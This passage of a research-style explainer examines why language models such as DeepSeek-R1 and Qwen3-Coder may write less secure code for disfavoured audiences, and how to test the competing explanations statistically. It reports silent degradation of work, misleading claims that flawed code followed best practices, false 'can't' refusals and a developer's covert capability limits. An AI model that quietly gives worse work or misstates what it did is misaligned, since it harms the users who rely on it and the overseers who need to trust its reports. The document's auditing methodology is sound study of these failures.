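# Why a language model may give some audiences worse work: directives, training data, instruction tuning and inferred intent, and how to test each

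## The question and the explanations on offer

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can do better or worse work on the same task depending on which person or group the prompt names as asking for the work or benefiting from it. This difference is called audience-dependent quality.

In the best-known case, the Washington Post reported in September 2025 that a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, wrote less secure computer code for groups the Chinese government disfavours. CrowdStrike, a US security firm, had found this by sending the model nearly identical requests in English and varying the region or cause the program would serve. Flaws were more common when the request mentioned the Islamic State, Tibet, Taiwan or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Helen Toner of Georgetown University told the Post that people had worried about this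 "largely without evidence", according to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*. DeepSeek had not answered the newspaper's request for comment.

Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* relays three possible explanations that Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, and other experts gave the Post. The model may be withholding or sabotaging help under directives from the Chinese government. The training data may contain poorer code from places like Tibet or Xinjiang and cleaner code in projects focused on the United States. Or the model, when told that a region is rebellious, may infer that it should produce flawed code, even though no one instructed it to.

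This version of the data explanation includes both accidental and deliberate causes. Code from Tibet might be poorer by accident, because less experienced developers wrote it, or by design, because somebody tampered with it. The experts suggested that American code might be cleaner because that would help DeepSeek win customers abroad, which would also be deliberate. An investigator who found bad Tibetan code in the training set would still not know whether inexperience or tampering had caused it.

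CrowdStrike published its own account two months later, in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). It reported that the rate of vulnerable code from DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek's flagship model of January 2025, rose from 19% to 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike wrote that it lacked the information to settle the cause, but it suggested an explanation. Chinese rules require generative AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so DeepSeek may have added training steps to comply. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model specifically to write insecure code. It found it more plausible that political training had unintentionally taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with negative characteristics, and that this association had affected its code. CrowdStrike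 suggested this might be emergent misalignment, a term that Jan Betley and colleagues use, in an abstract that Willison (2025) quotes, for broad bad behaviour that follows training on a narrow kind of bad output.

That is a fourth explanation, distinct from the Post's three. The intention in it is to censor.

The Republican congressman Darin LaHood did not keep this distinction. He told Politico that the research showed the Chinese Communist Party using any available tool to undermine US security. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, called that reading not entirely justified from a narrow technical point of view. The US consulting firm Booz Allen reported in *What's in America's Code?* (2026) that three of four newer Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code for US government users, but said twice that it had no proof of intent. It still recommended a ban,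 arguing that nobody could show the models to be trustworthy.

The right response depends on the cause. If a government ordered the flaws, there is little reason to trust the developer's assurances. If poor training text produced them, better text should help. If the model gives worse work to people it classes as bad, a model from any country may do the same to groups that its own training data portrays badly. CrowdStrike warned that other models might have their own trigger words. It is also uncertain whether there is a gap to explain. *gersonkroiz's Shortform* describes a failed outside attempt to reproduce the DeepSeek result, though it acknowledges that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its study design.

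### How a model is built and served

A language model begins as a base model. Developers train it on an enormous body of text and code, adjusting its weights so that it gives a higher probability to the word, or piece of a word, that actually comes next. The weights are the numbers that determine the model's output, and DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion of them. A base model continues text the way similar text tends to continue, and has no particular disposition to help anybody. If mentions of a place usually appear near amateurish code, the model is likely to produce amateurish code after a mention of that place, even without any opinion about the place.

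Instruction tuning is all the later training that turns the base model into an assistant. Developers show the model example answers, reward the answers that human or automated raters prefer, and teach it which requests to refuse. A company would naturally also teach the model how to handle political topics at this stage. Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, describes the same two stages in the system card (a long safety disclosure) for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. The card also lists text that other models generated among the sources of training data. The two stages are therefore not fully separate, because a new base model can pick up the habits of a finished assistant from the text it learns from.

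Once the model is running, it receives instructions from several sources. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that includes the company's own specification, the developers who build products on the model, and the users. A developer usually gives instructions through a system prompt, a standing text that comes before the user's message and sets out the model's role. CrowdStrike put its test phrases in the system prompt, which read "You are a helpful assistant that generates code", followed by words such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". Such a phrase is a modifier, which names an audience or a setting and has no bearing on the task.

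The company that runs a model can change the answers users get without changing the model's weights. It can use a classifier, a separate program that sorts requests, to look at each message first and block it or send it to a different model. It can also check answers before users see them, or add text to the prompt that users never see. Claude Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5, have the same weights and different safeguards, so a user of one can get answers that a user of the other would not.

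A model's name therefore doesn't reliably identify what someone has tested. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on China-sensitive topics to DeepSeek-R1 and a set of mostly Western models. R1's answers diverged from the other models' answers, but answers from the copy of R1 on Amazon's cloud service did not. The questions were political, but the same thing could happen with coding tasks. CrowdStrike avoided the problem by running the raw weights itself, which rules out any filter in DeepSeek's app or API.

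Pretraining (the making of the base model) and instruction tuning both change the same weights, and so would an order to sabotage, if DeepSeek had carried one out in training. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*, emphasizes having traced a similar gap in Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder to the weights. That finding alone locates the fault but does not show who or what put it there.

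### Refusing, limiting and quietly doing worse

A model can treat an audience differently openly or not. Refusal is the clearest open case, since the user knows the model has declined and can go elsewhere. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of CrowdStrike's tests. R1 shows its reasoning trace, the working text it produces before an answer. In some of the refusals, the trace contained a detailed plan for the program, but the model then replied only that it could not assist.

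A developer can also limit help openly. When Claude Fable 5's classifiers flag a request in Anthropic's apps, an older and weaker model answers instead, and the app notifies the user of the switch. At the time of release, the older model was Claude Opus 4.8.

Silent degradation is worse work with no notice that it is worse. In an example from CrowdStrike, R1 was asked to write code for processing PayPal payments. When the prompt contained only the task, the code was secure. When the prompt also said that the code was for a financial institution based in Tibet, R1 wrote secret values directly into the program, handled user data unsafely and produced invalid PHP, the language it was supposed to use. It then told the user that the code followed "PayPal's best practices".

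Nobody outside DeepSeek knows why that happened. In another recent case of silent degradation, though, the cause is on record because the developer announced it. The original system card for Anthropic's Fable 5 disclosed that the model would give less effective help with building frontier language models, and that users would not see when this was happening. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the passage. Anthropic named three methods: altering the prompt, steering (adding a direction to the model's internal activations while it runs), and a light form of extra training that changes only a small set of weights. It expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers and developers protested within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that by the next day the company had apologised and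 said it would make the safeguard visible.

The trigger was the kind of work, not the customer, so strictly this was not audience-dependent quality. It does show that a developer can degrade answers on purpose and without notice. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* points out that the same mechanism could single out a demographic group, a political party or one person, and that outsiders would find it very hard to tell. Such a mechanism could also contradict the model's training. Under Anthropic's published constitution, Claude should be open about any help it holds back, but the safeguard degraded answers without notice.

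*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* suggests that degrading answers silently has a practical advantage, because a visible block shows an attacker which attempts have failed, while a slightly worse answer reveals very little. But users who get the worse answer by mistake cannot complain, because they do not know. An investigator looking for silent degradation should therefore not expect complaints and has to compare outputs.

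Some behaviour falls in between, such as a refusal that gives the user a false reason. *Won't vs. Can't* describes Claude 3 Sonnet, an older model, which could draw pictures out of text characters but often claimed it couldn't when it perceived the subject as harmful.

### The person asking and the person who benefits

CrowdStrike's prompts described the organisation that the code was for, with phrases like "run by the Falun Gong" or "based in Tibet", but did not identify the programmer. Slashdot's summary of the Post story misdescribes this test when it says that DeepSeek gives weaker code "when programmers identify as linked to Falun Gong". Booz Allen similarly lists "who is asking" among its questions, but most of the triggers in its technical appendix specify who the work is for, in the form "for a United States federal agency".

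Requesters and beneficiaries are easy to confuse, and a prompt can also describe the assistant or mention only a topic. Some of Booz Allen's longer prompts tell the model that it is a senior engineer at a US defence contractor, which gives an identity to the assistant, not the user. One of CrowdStrike's modifiers, "in the context of the South China Sea disputes", names a topic but no audience. Most of the published evidence concerns beneficiaries and may not apply to requesters. A model that has merely learned to link the word "Tibet" with poor code should react to the word wherever it appears, while one that responds to who is involved might treat a Tibetan bank's contractor differently from the bank. A company that wanted to disadvantage certain customers could also identify them by their accounts instead of their prompts, and a test that varies only the wording would not detect this.

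### Four explanations, defined

With the stages in view, the explanations can take a more exact form than they had in the press.

| Explanation | What has to be true | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate directive | A developer or government decided that certain audiences should get worse work, and someone carried the decision out | Training, hidden instructions or the service around the model |
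| Biased training data | Mentions of an audience occur alongside lower-quality work in the training text, and the model reproduces the association | Making of the base model |
| Side effect of instruction tuning | Training with some other aim, such as political conformity or refusal, also made the work worse for that audience | Instruction tuning |
| Inferred badness | The model concludes from the prompt that the requester, beneficiary or purpose is bad, and its work gets worse with no instruction to that effect | While the model is answering |

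The definition of a directive is deliberately narrow. A law that makes companies censor their models is a directive in the ordinary sense, but it counts as one here only if somebody decided that the disfavoured group should receive worse work. Tampered code in the training set counts as biased data if an outsider planted it, and as a directive if the developer planted it to get this result.

The biased training data explanation is also narrow, because it requires the data to contain bad work next to the group's name, not merely bad opinions. One Slashdot reader proposed that Chinese text is full of hostility to Falun Gong, so a model that sees the name infers that the user wants bad things and writes bad code to match. That theory starts with biased data, but it attributes the bad code to what the model infers about the user.

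As the example suggests, several of the four explanations can be true together. A directive concerns what somebody decided. Biased data and tuning side effects concern where the model picked up a habit. Inferred badness concerns what happens when the model answers, which must itself have an origin somewhere in training. In CrowdStrike's account, the state requires political conformity, the developer trains for it, and the model comes to associate certain names with something negative and writes worse code as a result. The people involved may all have meant to censor without any of them meaning to break a payment system.

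This makes some striking evidence weaker than it looks. In a reasoning trace that Booz Allen recorded, MiniMax M2.5, another Chinese model, quoted a rule against helping with military systems. It then wrote the air-defence code anyway, with more bugs than usual. Booz Allen regards such traces as the most direct evidence available of how training policy affects output. But the quoted rule is about refusing, so it shows that somebody wanted the model to decline military work, but not whether anybody wanted the work done badly.

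The explanations directly conflict only on particular points. If a base model already writes worse code for Tibet, that part of the gap cannot come from instruction tuning, which hasn't happened yet. If a gap appears in one company's service but disappears when someone else runs the same weights with the same prompts and settings, something in the service causes it.

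## Measuring whether the gap is real

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a secure program on one run and a flawed one on the next. A single bad program for a Tibetan bank is therefore weak evidence of a gap. A real gap would appear as a higher rate of flaws across many answers when only the audience changes.

To measure the gap, an investigator chooses a set of tasks, writes prompts for each task that differ only in the audience modifier, and sends every prompt several times. A grader then marks the answers without knowing which prompt produced them, and the investigator compares the rates of flaws. It helps to decide in advance which comparisons will count, because a large experiment allows many, some of which may show a gap by chance.

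Varying only the modifier is hard. In some of Booz Allen's tests, the neutral prompt described the model as a senior software engineer and included little else. The American version added that the engineer worked on classified systems, that all code had to pass a rigorous security review, and that the engineer took pride in hardened code. If those two prompts produce different code, the added security language could be the cause. The American and Chinese versions make a fairer comparison because the Chinese version had matching language about Chinese security standards.

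Running each prompt more than once also matters, because Booz Allen found that the same phrase could lead a model to refuse on one run and write poor code on another. It noted that most companies vetting a model before purchase run each prompt only once.

### CrowdStrike's experiment

CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in 10 security categories, such as database access, web development and cryptography. It combined them with two kinds of modifier. One described a setting, such as "for a financial institution" or "for an industrial control system", and the other named a place or group, such as "based in Tibet" or "run by Uyghurs". There were 12 options for the setting and 9 for the place or group, including "none" in each, which makes 108 combinations. Another 13 modifiers named particular organisations, including CrowdStrike, for a total of 121 configurations.

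CrowdStrike combined each of the 50 tasks with all 121 configurations, which gives 6,050 different prompts. It sent each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. Each configuration, such as the industrial control system in Tibet, therefore accounts for 250 requests per model.

There was too much code to review by hand, so CrowdStrike used an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. The judge scored each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). DeepSeek-R1's rise from 19% to 27.2% vulnerable code is based on these scores. CrowdStrike also reported that mentioning Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet led to a statistically significant drop in code security, but it did not name the test it used or give the rates for each group. The differences were often even larger in a distilled model, a smaller existing model that DeepSeek had trained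 on R1's answers.

In a follow-up, CrowdStrike gave R1 a longer prompt that contained several of the trigger words and asked for a whole web application. R1 produced a working site called "Uyghurs Unchained", with a signup form, a user database and an admin panel. But it left out session management and authentication, the parts that check who a visitor is, so anyone could open the admin panel and read the users' data. CrowdStrike repeated the request and found severe flaws every time. In 35% of the versions, R1 stored passwords with weak scrambling or none.

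This result is striking, but its control is weak. For comparison, CrowdStrike asked for a football fan club's website and found flaws that were "by no means as severe". It didn't report how many trials it ran for either site, or give a football figure to compare with the 35%. The requests also differ in more than politics, since a site for a persecuted minority and a site for football fans might need different features. A reader who knows which site is which may also judge the missing login more harshly in one of them. A better control would have been an otherwise identical site for another ethnic community, graded blind with the same checklist.

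### Which baseline to subtract

The comparison between 19% and 27.2% has a separate problem, which is that one prompt has no modifier while the other mentions both an industrial control system and Tibet. Code for industrial control systems might be worse regardless of where the system is.

The Washington Post's earlier story contains the missing figure. According to Slashdot's extract, 22.8% of the answers had flaws when the request was for an industrial control system and named no group, and 42.1% had flaws when the Islamic State would be running the system. Compared with that 22.8% baseline, mentioning Tibet adds 4.4 percentage points instead of 8.2. The relative increase is then 19%, down from the 43% that CrowdStrike rounded to "almost 50%".

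That subtraction is valid only if the Post and CrowdStrike's own account two months later describe the same data, which they probably do. Both give a 45% refusal rate for Falun Gong, and both single out industrial control systems. The percentages also fit the design, since 22.8% is exactly 57 answers out of 250 and 27.2% is exactly 68. This is only modest evidence, because one in four percentages with a single decimal would correspond to a whole number of answers. CrowdStrike could settle this by publishing its counts.

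News coverage blurred this distinction. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* gave about 23% as the figure for "standard responses", which makes the rate for industrial control systems sound like the model's ordinary rate. Tom's Hardware correctly tied the figure to industrial control systems, but its headline reported nearly twice as many flaws for the Islamic State, Falun Gong, Tibet and Taiwan. In the article itself, only the Islamic State figure was close to that.

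### How many answers are enough

A study's power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. They also usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm, meaning a "significant" result when there is no real difference. For two rates, p₁ and p₂, the number of independent answers needed in each arm (the set of answers produced under one condition) is approximately:

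n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false alarm rate and the 0.84 to the 80% power. Because the gap is squared in the denominator, halving it roughly quadruples the number of answers needed. Detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2% takes about 410 answers per arm. Detecting a rise from 22.8% to 27.2%, the comparison that isolates Tibet, takes about 1,515.

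A single configuration in CrowdStrike's experiment had 250 answers. With that many in each arm, the difference between 19% and 27.2% would be narrowly significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, with a p-value of about 0.03. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the modifier had no effect.) The difference between 22.8% and 27.2%, which amounts to 11 extra flawed answers, would be far from significant, with a p-value of about 0.25.

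The number of comparisons makes this worse. If an investigator tests 120 configurations against the baseline and none has any effect, about six will look significant at the 5% level. If every configuration had a true flaw rate of 19% and was measured on 250 answers, the highest of the 120 measured rates would be expected to reach about 25% by chance alone. A rate of 27.2% is therefore less remarkable as one of the worst results among many than it would be as the only result. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. It is strict and considerably raises the number of answers needed.

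| Rates compared | Answers per arm, one planned comparison | Corrected for 8 comparisons | Corrected for 120 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% and 27.2% | 410 | 670 | 1,000 |
| 22.8% and 27.2% | 1,515 | 2,470 | 3,690 |

Pooling the results across settings gives a stronger test. CrowdStrike used each place or group in all 12 settings, so it had 3,000 requests mentioning Tibet and 3,000 with the same settings and no group. Comparing those totals tests whether mentioning Tibet makes the code worse on average across settings such as banks, hospitals and control systems. Differences between settings don't bias the comparison, because each setting appears equally often on both sides. Pooling also leaves only eight comparisons, one for each place or group, and 3,000 answers on each side would be enough to detect even a 4.4-point gap. The drawback is that pooling can hide an effect that occurs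 in only one setting. CrowdStrike's statement that Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet had significant effects may well rest on totals like these, but outsiders can't tell without seeing them. If it does, the company's evidence is considerably stronger than the one example it chose to publish.

All these figures assume independent answers, which CrowdStrike's were not. Its 250 answers per configuration were five attempts at each of 50 tasks. If a task is easy, all five attempts will probably be secure, and the fifth adds little information. With a correlation of 0.5 between attempts at the same task, 250 answers estimate the flaw rate about as precisely as 83 independent ones. Using the same tasks in both arms recovers some of the lost precision, since a hard task is hard in both.

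But a few tasks could still produce the whole gap. The rise from 19% to 27.2% is about 20 extra flawed answers, and four tasks that went from always secure to always flawed would account for it even if the other 46 were unchanged. That might be a real effect on those four tasks, but it would hardly support a general claim about code for Tibet. An investigator should therefore calculate the difference for each task and test whether the 50 differences are reliably above zero. For the same reason, money for additional runs is usually better spent on new tasks than on more attempts at the old ones.

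### Whether the judge can be trusted

To check its judge, CrowdStrike had one person score 85 randomly selected answers on the same scale. The judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy, which means it disagreed with the person on eight answers. Its F1 score was 0.89. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when most of the answers the judge flags are vulnerable and it flags most of the vulnerable answers. CrowdStrike called the judge "reasonably reliable", which seems fair for its overall accuracy.

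The judge's errors do not create a gap if they are equally common for every audience, but they do make a real gap look smaller. If the judge correctly labels 90% of vulnerable answers and 90% of secure ones, a true difference of ten points will appear as eight.

A judge that wrongly flags secure answers more often for some audiences than for others could create an apparent gap even if the code were equally secure. Suppose that it wrongly flags 5% of secure answers in general, but 15% of those that mention Tibet. About four in five of R1's answers are secure, so this alone would raise the apparent flaw rate by about eight points, which is CrowdStrike's entire headline gap. The 85 human scores could not have revealed such a bias, because they come to less than one answer for each of the 121 configurations.

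The judge is itself a language model, so it might have the same fault that the investigator is looking for. CrowdStrike does not say whether the judge saw the modifiers. Hiding the prompt would not have been enough, because the audience's name often appears in the code, in a page title or a comment, as with the "Uyghurs Unchained" site. An investigator should replace such names before grading. The investigator should also test the judge directly by having it grade copies of one program that differ only in the customer's name. Any difference in the scores would then come from the judge.

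Other graders avoid some of these problems. Researchers can ask a judge a narrow question about each task, such as whether a function that looks up a user in a database allows SQL injection, an attack in which somebody types database commands into a form. The answer depends on how the program builds its database query, so the judge's general impression of the code should have little effect. Researchers can also use static analysis, in which a program searches the code for known dangerous patterns without running it. Static analysis cannot be biased by the word "Tibet", but it misses flaws that fit none of those patterns. Booz Allen said that standard scanners missed many of the flaws it found.

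The most direct approach is to run the program and attack it. Luria describes this method in the Qwen3-Coder study by Hirundo, a company that sells modified models. Hirundo used BaxBench, a public benchmark with ready-made attacks, and counted an app as hackable only if an attack worked. A successful attack is hard to dispute, but the program has to run before it can be attacked, and worse work often means a program that does not run. R1's payment code for the Tibetan bank was invalid PHP, so a test like this would have excluded it even though it was useless to the customer. Broken programs therefore need to be counted separately in the results.

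### How refusals distort the comparison

Refusals remove answers from the sample, possibly unevenly, so they can change the measured flaw rate even when the code the model writes stays the same. For example, if half the tasks are difficult, with a flaw rate of 36%, and half are easy, with a flaw rate of 2%, the average is 19%. If the model refuses 45% of the requests from a certain group, turning down 80% of the easy tasks and 10% of the difficult ones, the flaw rate among the remaining answers rises to 30%. If those two refusal rates were swapped, the flaw rate would fall to 8%.

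The Post reported that R1 refused 61% of requests for the Islamic State, according to Slashdot. If that rate held for industrial control systems too, the 42.1% flaw rate must exclude refusals, since the two figures add up to more than 100%. Of every 100 such requests, R1 would have refused 61 and written flawed code for about 16, compared with about 23 for a control system with no named group. Someone asking on behalf of the Islamic State would have been less likely to receive flawed code because they were less likely to receive any code. A larger share of the code R1 did write for the Islamic State was flawed, but that comparison covers a minority of the requests, and nobody has published which ones.

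This objection mostly doesn't apply to the Tibet figure. According to the same story, R1 flatly refused requests only when the work was for the Islamic State or Falun Gong, so few answers should be missing for Tibet, Taiwan and the Uyghurs. In that respect, the smaller gap for Tibet is more informative than the much larger one for the Islamic State.

An investigator can reduce the bias from refusals by reporting refusals, flawed answers and sound answers separately, as shares of all requests. Comparing only tasks that the model attempted for both audiences also helps, but it does not remove the bias entirely, because a model may answer a prompt on one run and refuse it on the next, and the runs on which it answers may be unusual. The safest check is to calculate the result twice, first as if every refused request would have produced secure code and then as if every one would have produced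 flawed code. With 61% refusals, the true rate of flawed code for the Islamic State could be anywhere between 16% and 77%. That range is too wide to show whether the model writes worse code for that audience.

Booz Allen's study lost even more of its sample to refusals. It made 3,389 test runs, some with prompts designed to test for refusals, but scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities. That is an average of about 200 per model, spread across several coding tasks and up to 27 different phrases.

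### The attempt that found nothing

Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh tried to reproduce CrowdStrike's result while working in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Kroiz described the outcome online in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*. They tried four approaches, using two of the prominent triggers from CrowdStrike's account and a control.

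They first copied CrowdStrike's method on a smaller scale, with 20 tasks, five answers to each prompt and an LLM judge that scored the answers from 1 to 5. They then replaced the scores with yes-or-no questions specific to each task, such as whether the code allowed SQL injection. Neither version showed a noticeable difference between the triggers and the control.

Next, gersonkroiz and his colleague tested whether R1 became worse at programming, apart from security. They gave it problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming exercises, and some they had written themselves in the style of SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair real software. R1 solved the problems normally, even when the prompt said that the customer, a fictional maker of control systems for water treatment plants, was promoting Falun Gong's ideology and wanted to take over every Chinese company in its industry.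 It began to refuse only when they added that the company was affiliated with a "Falun Gong terrorist group".

Finally, they ran the two triggers and the control on 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a dataset that Meta and CrowdStrike created, and used static analysis instead of a judge. They again saw no noticeable difference.

The four failures are not decisive, because the experiments were small. Each arm had 100 answers, five for each of twenty tasks. If the true rates were CrowdStrike's 19% and 27.2%, an experiment of that size would have had about a 28% chance of detecting the difference. The chance would have been lower still for the 4.4-point gap. If the static analysis test had 282 samples per condition, it had roughly a 64% chance of detecting an 8.2-point gap at CrowdStrike's baseline, though static analysis might not catch the same flaws. The small experiments do count against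 a gap as large as the one reported for the Islamic State. They would have had about an 85% chance of detecting a rise from 22.8% to 42.1% if either of their two triggers had caused one.

The baseline was also very different. A commenter noticed that the judge had marked 85% of R1's answers as vulnerable even with no trigger in the prompt. gersonkroiz suggested that the tasks might have been too difficult or the judge's instructions poor, and said he had tried several variants of both without success. The commenter then read some of the answers and concluded that the judge had marked them correctly.

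A flaw rate of 85% leaves little room for an increase. If a trigger multiplied the odds of a flaw by as much as in CrowdStrike's example, the rate would rise only to about 90%, and a test with 100 answers per arm would have about a 19% chance of detecting the increase. Tasks that the model fails about half the time, or somewhat less, make a gap much easier to detect.

Flaw rates depend heavily on the tasks and the grading, which is how one team could find R1's code vulnerable 19% of the time and another 85%. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a study by Ilya Kabanov that gave 200 tasks to four newer American models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, but only 24% to 36% of the answers both worked and avoided the flaw each task tested for. The tasks in the failed replication seem to have been similar,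 with one tempting insecure solution and one secure one. Absolute rates therefore cannot be compared across studies, and only the difference between two arms of the same study is meaningful.

gersonkroiz was careful about what the failure showed. Besides noting the missing details in CrowdStrike's account, the post said that the failure might be "an artifact of our approach" and that neither researcher had a background in security. Those caveats are reasonable, and the calculations above add another. The replication gives little reason to believe in an effect, and it is also too small to rule out one of the size that CrowdStrike reported for Tibet.

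### Later tests on Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek

The later studies changed the models, tasks and grading, so they test the general idea rather than CrowdStrike's specific result. In May 2026, Booz Allen asked five models to build the same administration software for a US government agency and for no specified user. It measured the change in a vulnerability score rather than the share of answers with flaws.

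| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US government agency |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | −18% |

Only one of these increases is large, and percentage increases exaggerate differences when the starting score is low. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* pointed out that Kimi had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five models, below the American one, and that Booz Allen sells AI evaluation services. Booz Allen called the results a snapshot from a single experiment.

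Outside experts disagreed about how much the study proved. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told Fox News that the firm had not published enough evidence to support its causal claims or to generalise about Chinese models as a class. The table supports his point about generalising. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, found the study credible but thought the difference in security was "probably not that large in practice".

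In October 2026, Hirundo tested the model with the largest increase, a version of Qwen3-Coder with 30 billion parameters. The model built the same app, a service that stores users' secrets, 190 times for each named customer. Luria reported that the apps were 19% more likely to be hackable when the customer was a US defence contractor than when it was a Chinese one. The rates were 70% and 59%, according to a Japanese news article, *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立* (三村, 2026).

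An 11-point gap with 190 apps on each side has a p-value of about 0.02, which would be significant if it were the only planned comparison. But Hirundo reported three gaps, each measuring something different. The first is between American and Chinese contractors on hackability. The second is about whether apps for a Hong Kong democracy group leaked users' secrets. The third is between the American contractor and neutral customers when the prompt also asked for secure code, with only 70 apps for the contractor. Correcting for three comparisons would lower the significance threshold to about 0.017, which the 11-point gap would narrowly miss. Detecting a gap of that size with the usual 80% power would have taken about 290 apps per customer.

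Using a single task removed one source of noise, but the finding may apply only to that kind of app. Comparing an American customer with a Chinese one also doesn't show whether the model did worse for the first or better for the second. Hirundo has a commercial interest in the result, since it offers a modified Qwen3-Coder that it says no longer has the gaps. Still, two firms using different graders found a gap in the same direction in Qwen3-Coder. Nobody has reproduced the published gap in DeepSeek-R1, so Qwen3-Coder is the better candidate for further investigation.

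Claude's result in the Booz Allen study complicates all of these comparisons. Claude wrote more secure code when the customer was a US government agency. A sensible engineer might do the same, since an agency's systems are likely to be targets. The phrase "for a US federal agency" is therefore somewhat relevant to the task, and a model that ignores it misses a reason to be careful. A change in the score may also reflect what the model associates with government software in general, rather than any view of the United States.

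## Ruling out causes that involve no view of the audience

Even a large, repeatable gap in code quality may have nothing to do with how the model views the audience. Adding "based in Tibet" to a prompt makes it longer, introduces an uncommon word and may change what a good program needs to contain. If an investigator sends the requests that mention Tibet on a different day from the others, they may also reach a different server. Any of these differences can affect the code.

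### Distraction by irrelevant text

Language models often do worse when a prompt contains an irrelevant statement. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studied this in five small base models. In one example, the model had to complete the sentence "The capital of Germany is". Putting "Computers are useful" in front lowered the model's internal score for "Berlin" by 1.1. The scale is logarithmic, so if no other word's score changed, the odds of "Berlin" would fall to about a third. A longer sentence about computers lowered the score by 2.3, and the single word "Calculator" by only 0.2.

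Kukreja and colleagues traced part of the loss to a few attention heads, the components that control how much each earlier word influences the next one. These heads attended partly to the irrelevant sentence and passed on less information from the question. Blocking attention from about ten heads (roughly 1% of the total) to the added text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on four tests of arithmetic and question answering. None of the tests involved code, but the base models had no instruction tuning and the added sentences had no political content, so this kind of loss can occur without either.

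The effect can be large in the model family that CrowdStrike tested. In *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026), an updated DeepSeek-R1 had a combined score of 72.4 on eleven sets of problems with a clean prompt, and 54.1 when the prompt also contained a random document. The combined score is a harmonic mean, which gives the most weight to a model's worst results. An ordinary average falls less, from 75.8 to 64.3, or by 15%. A whole document is also a much bigger distraction than a three-word phrase, and again none of the problems were coding tasks.

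A small distilled version of R1 lost about 25% on the same ordinary average. If distilled models are easier to distract, that could help explain why CrowdStrike often found larger gaps in a distilled model than in R1. Some models are much easier to distract than others, so an investigator has to measure distraction in the model under test. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), a DeepSeek-R1 model with 14 billion parameters solved 65% of logic problems when the prompt contained 64 irrelevant rules, while several other models solved all of them even with 128.

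### Subtracting a placebo

Distraction can be tested with a placebo modifier, a phrase of similar form that should have no effect under any of the four explanations. Suppose that a model writes secure code in 80% of its answers when the prompt names nobody. With "run by Uyghurs" the share falls to 74%, and with "run by beekeepers" it falls to 75%. Beekeepers serve as the placebo because presumably neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese government has a policy on them. If the two phrases are equally distracting, distraction accounts for five of the six points lost with "run by Uyghurs", leaving one to explain.

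Detecting the 6-point drop with the usual 80% power would take about 770 answers per arm, but distinguishing 74% from 75% would take about 30,000. With 3,000 answers per arm, the 95% confidence interval for the remaining one-point difference would run from 1.2 points in the Uyghurs' favour to 3.2 points against them. Reporting only the significant 6-point drop would be misleading, but the investigator could fairly say that any effect specific to Uyghurs is probably no more than about three points.

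A good placebo matches the real modifier in length, grammar and rarity. "Uyghurs" is a less common word than "beekeepers", and models split uncommon words into more pieces, which might itself affect the answer. "Run by Ladins" is a closer match, since Ladins are a small ethnic group in the Italian Alps. Beekeepers may also suggest a hobby website with modest security needs. Every placebo has some peculiarity like this, so it is better to use many. Even if "run by Uyghurs" affects the answer no differently from 19 placebos, it has a one in twenty chance of giving the worst result of the 20.

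The choice of placebo also determines what is subtracted. If training data linked small ethnic groups in general to poor code, the placebo "run by Ladins" would also lead to worse code, and subtracting its effect would hide part of a real audience effect. Results for ethnic and non-ethnic placebos are therefore worth reporting separately.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) uses a similar design to test for racial bias in decisions such as hiring. Some of its prompts vary only a hobby or a neighbourhood. Others compare made-up groups of people of the same race, to show how often the method finds a gap where none exists. The study also plants disparities to check that its method can detect them. Someone testing code could do the same by replacing a known share of the secure programs in one arm with flawed ones before grading.

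CrowdStrike's published figures can't be used for that subtraction in the case of Tibet. The 4.4-point gap that remains after allowing for the industrial control system is between prompts that mention Tibet and prompts that name no place, so some of it might also appear if the prompts said "based in Tyrol" instead.

### Wording and unclear requests

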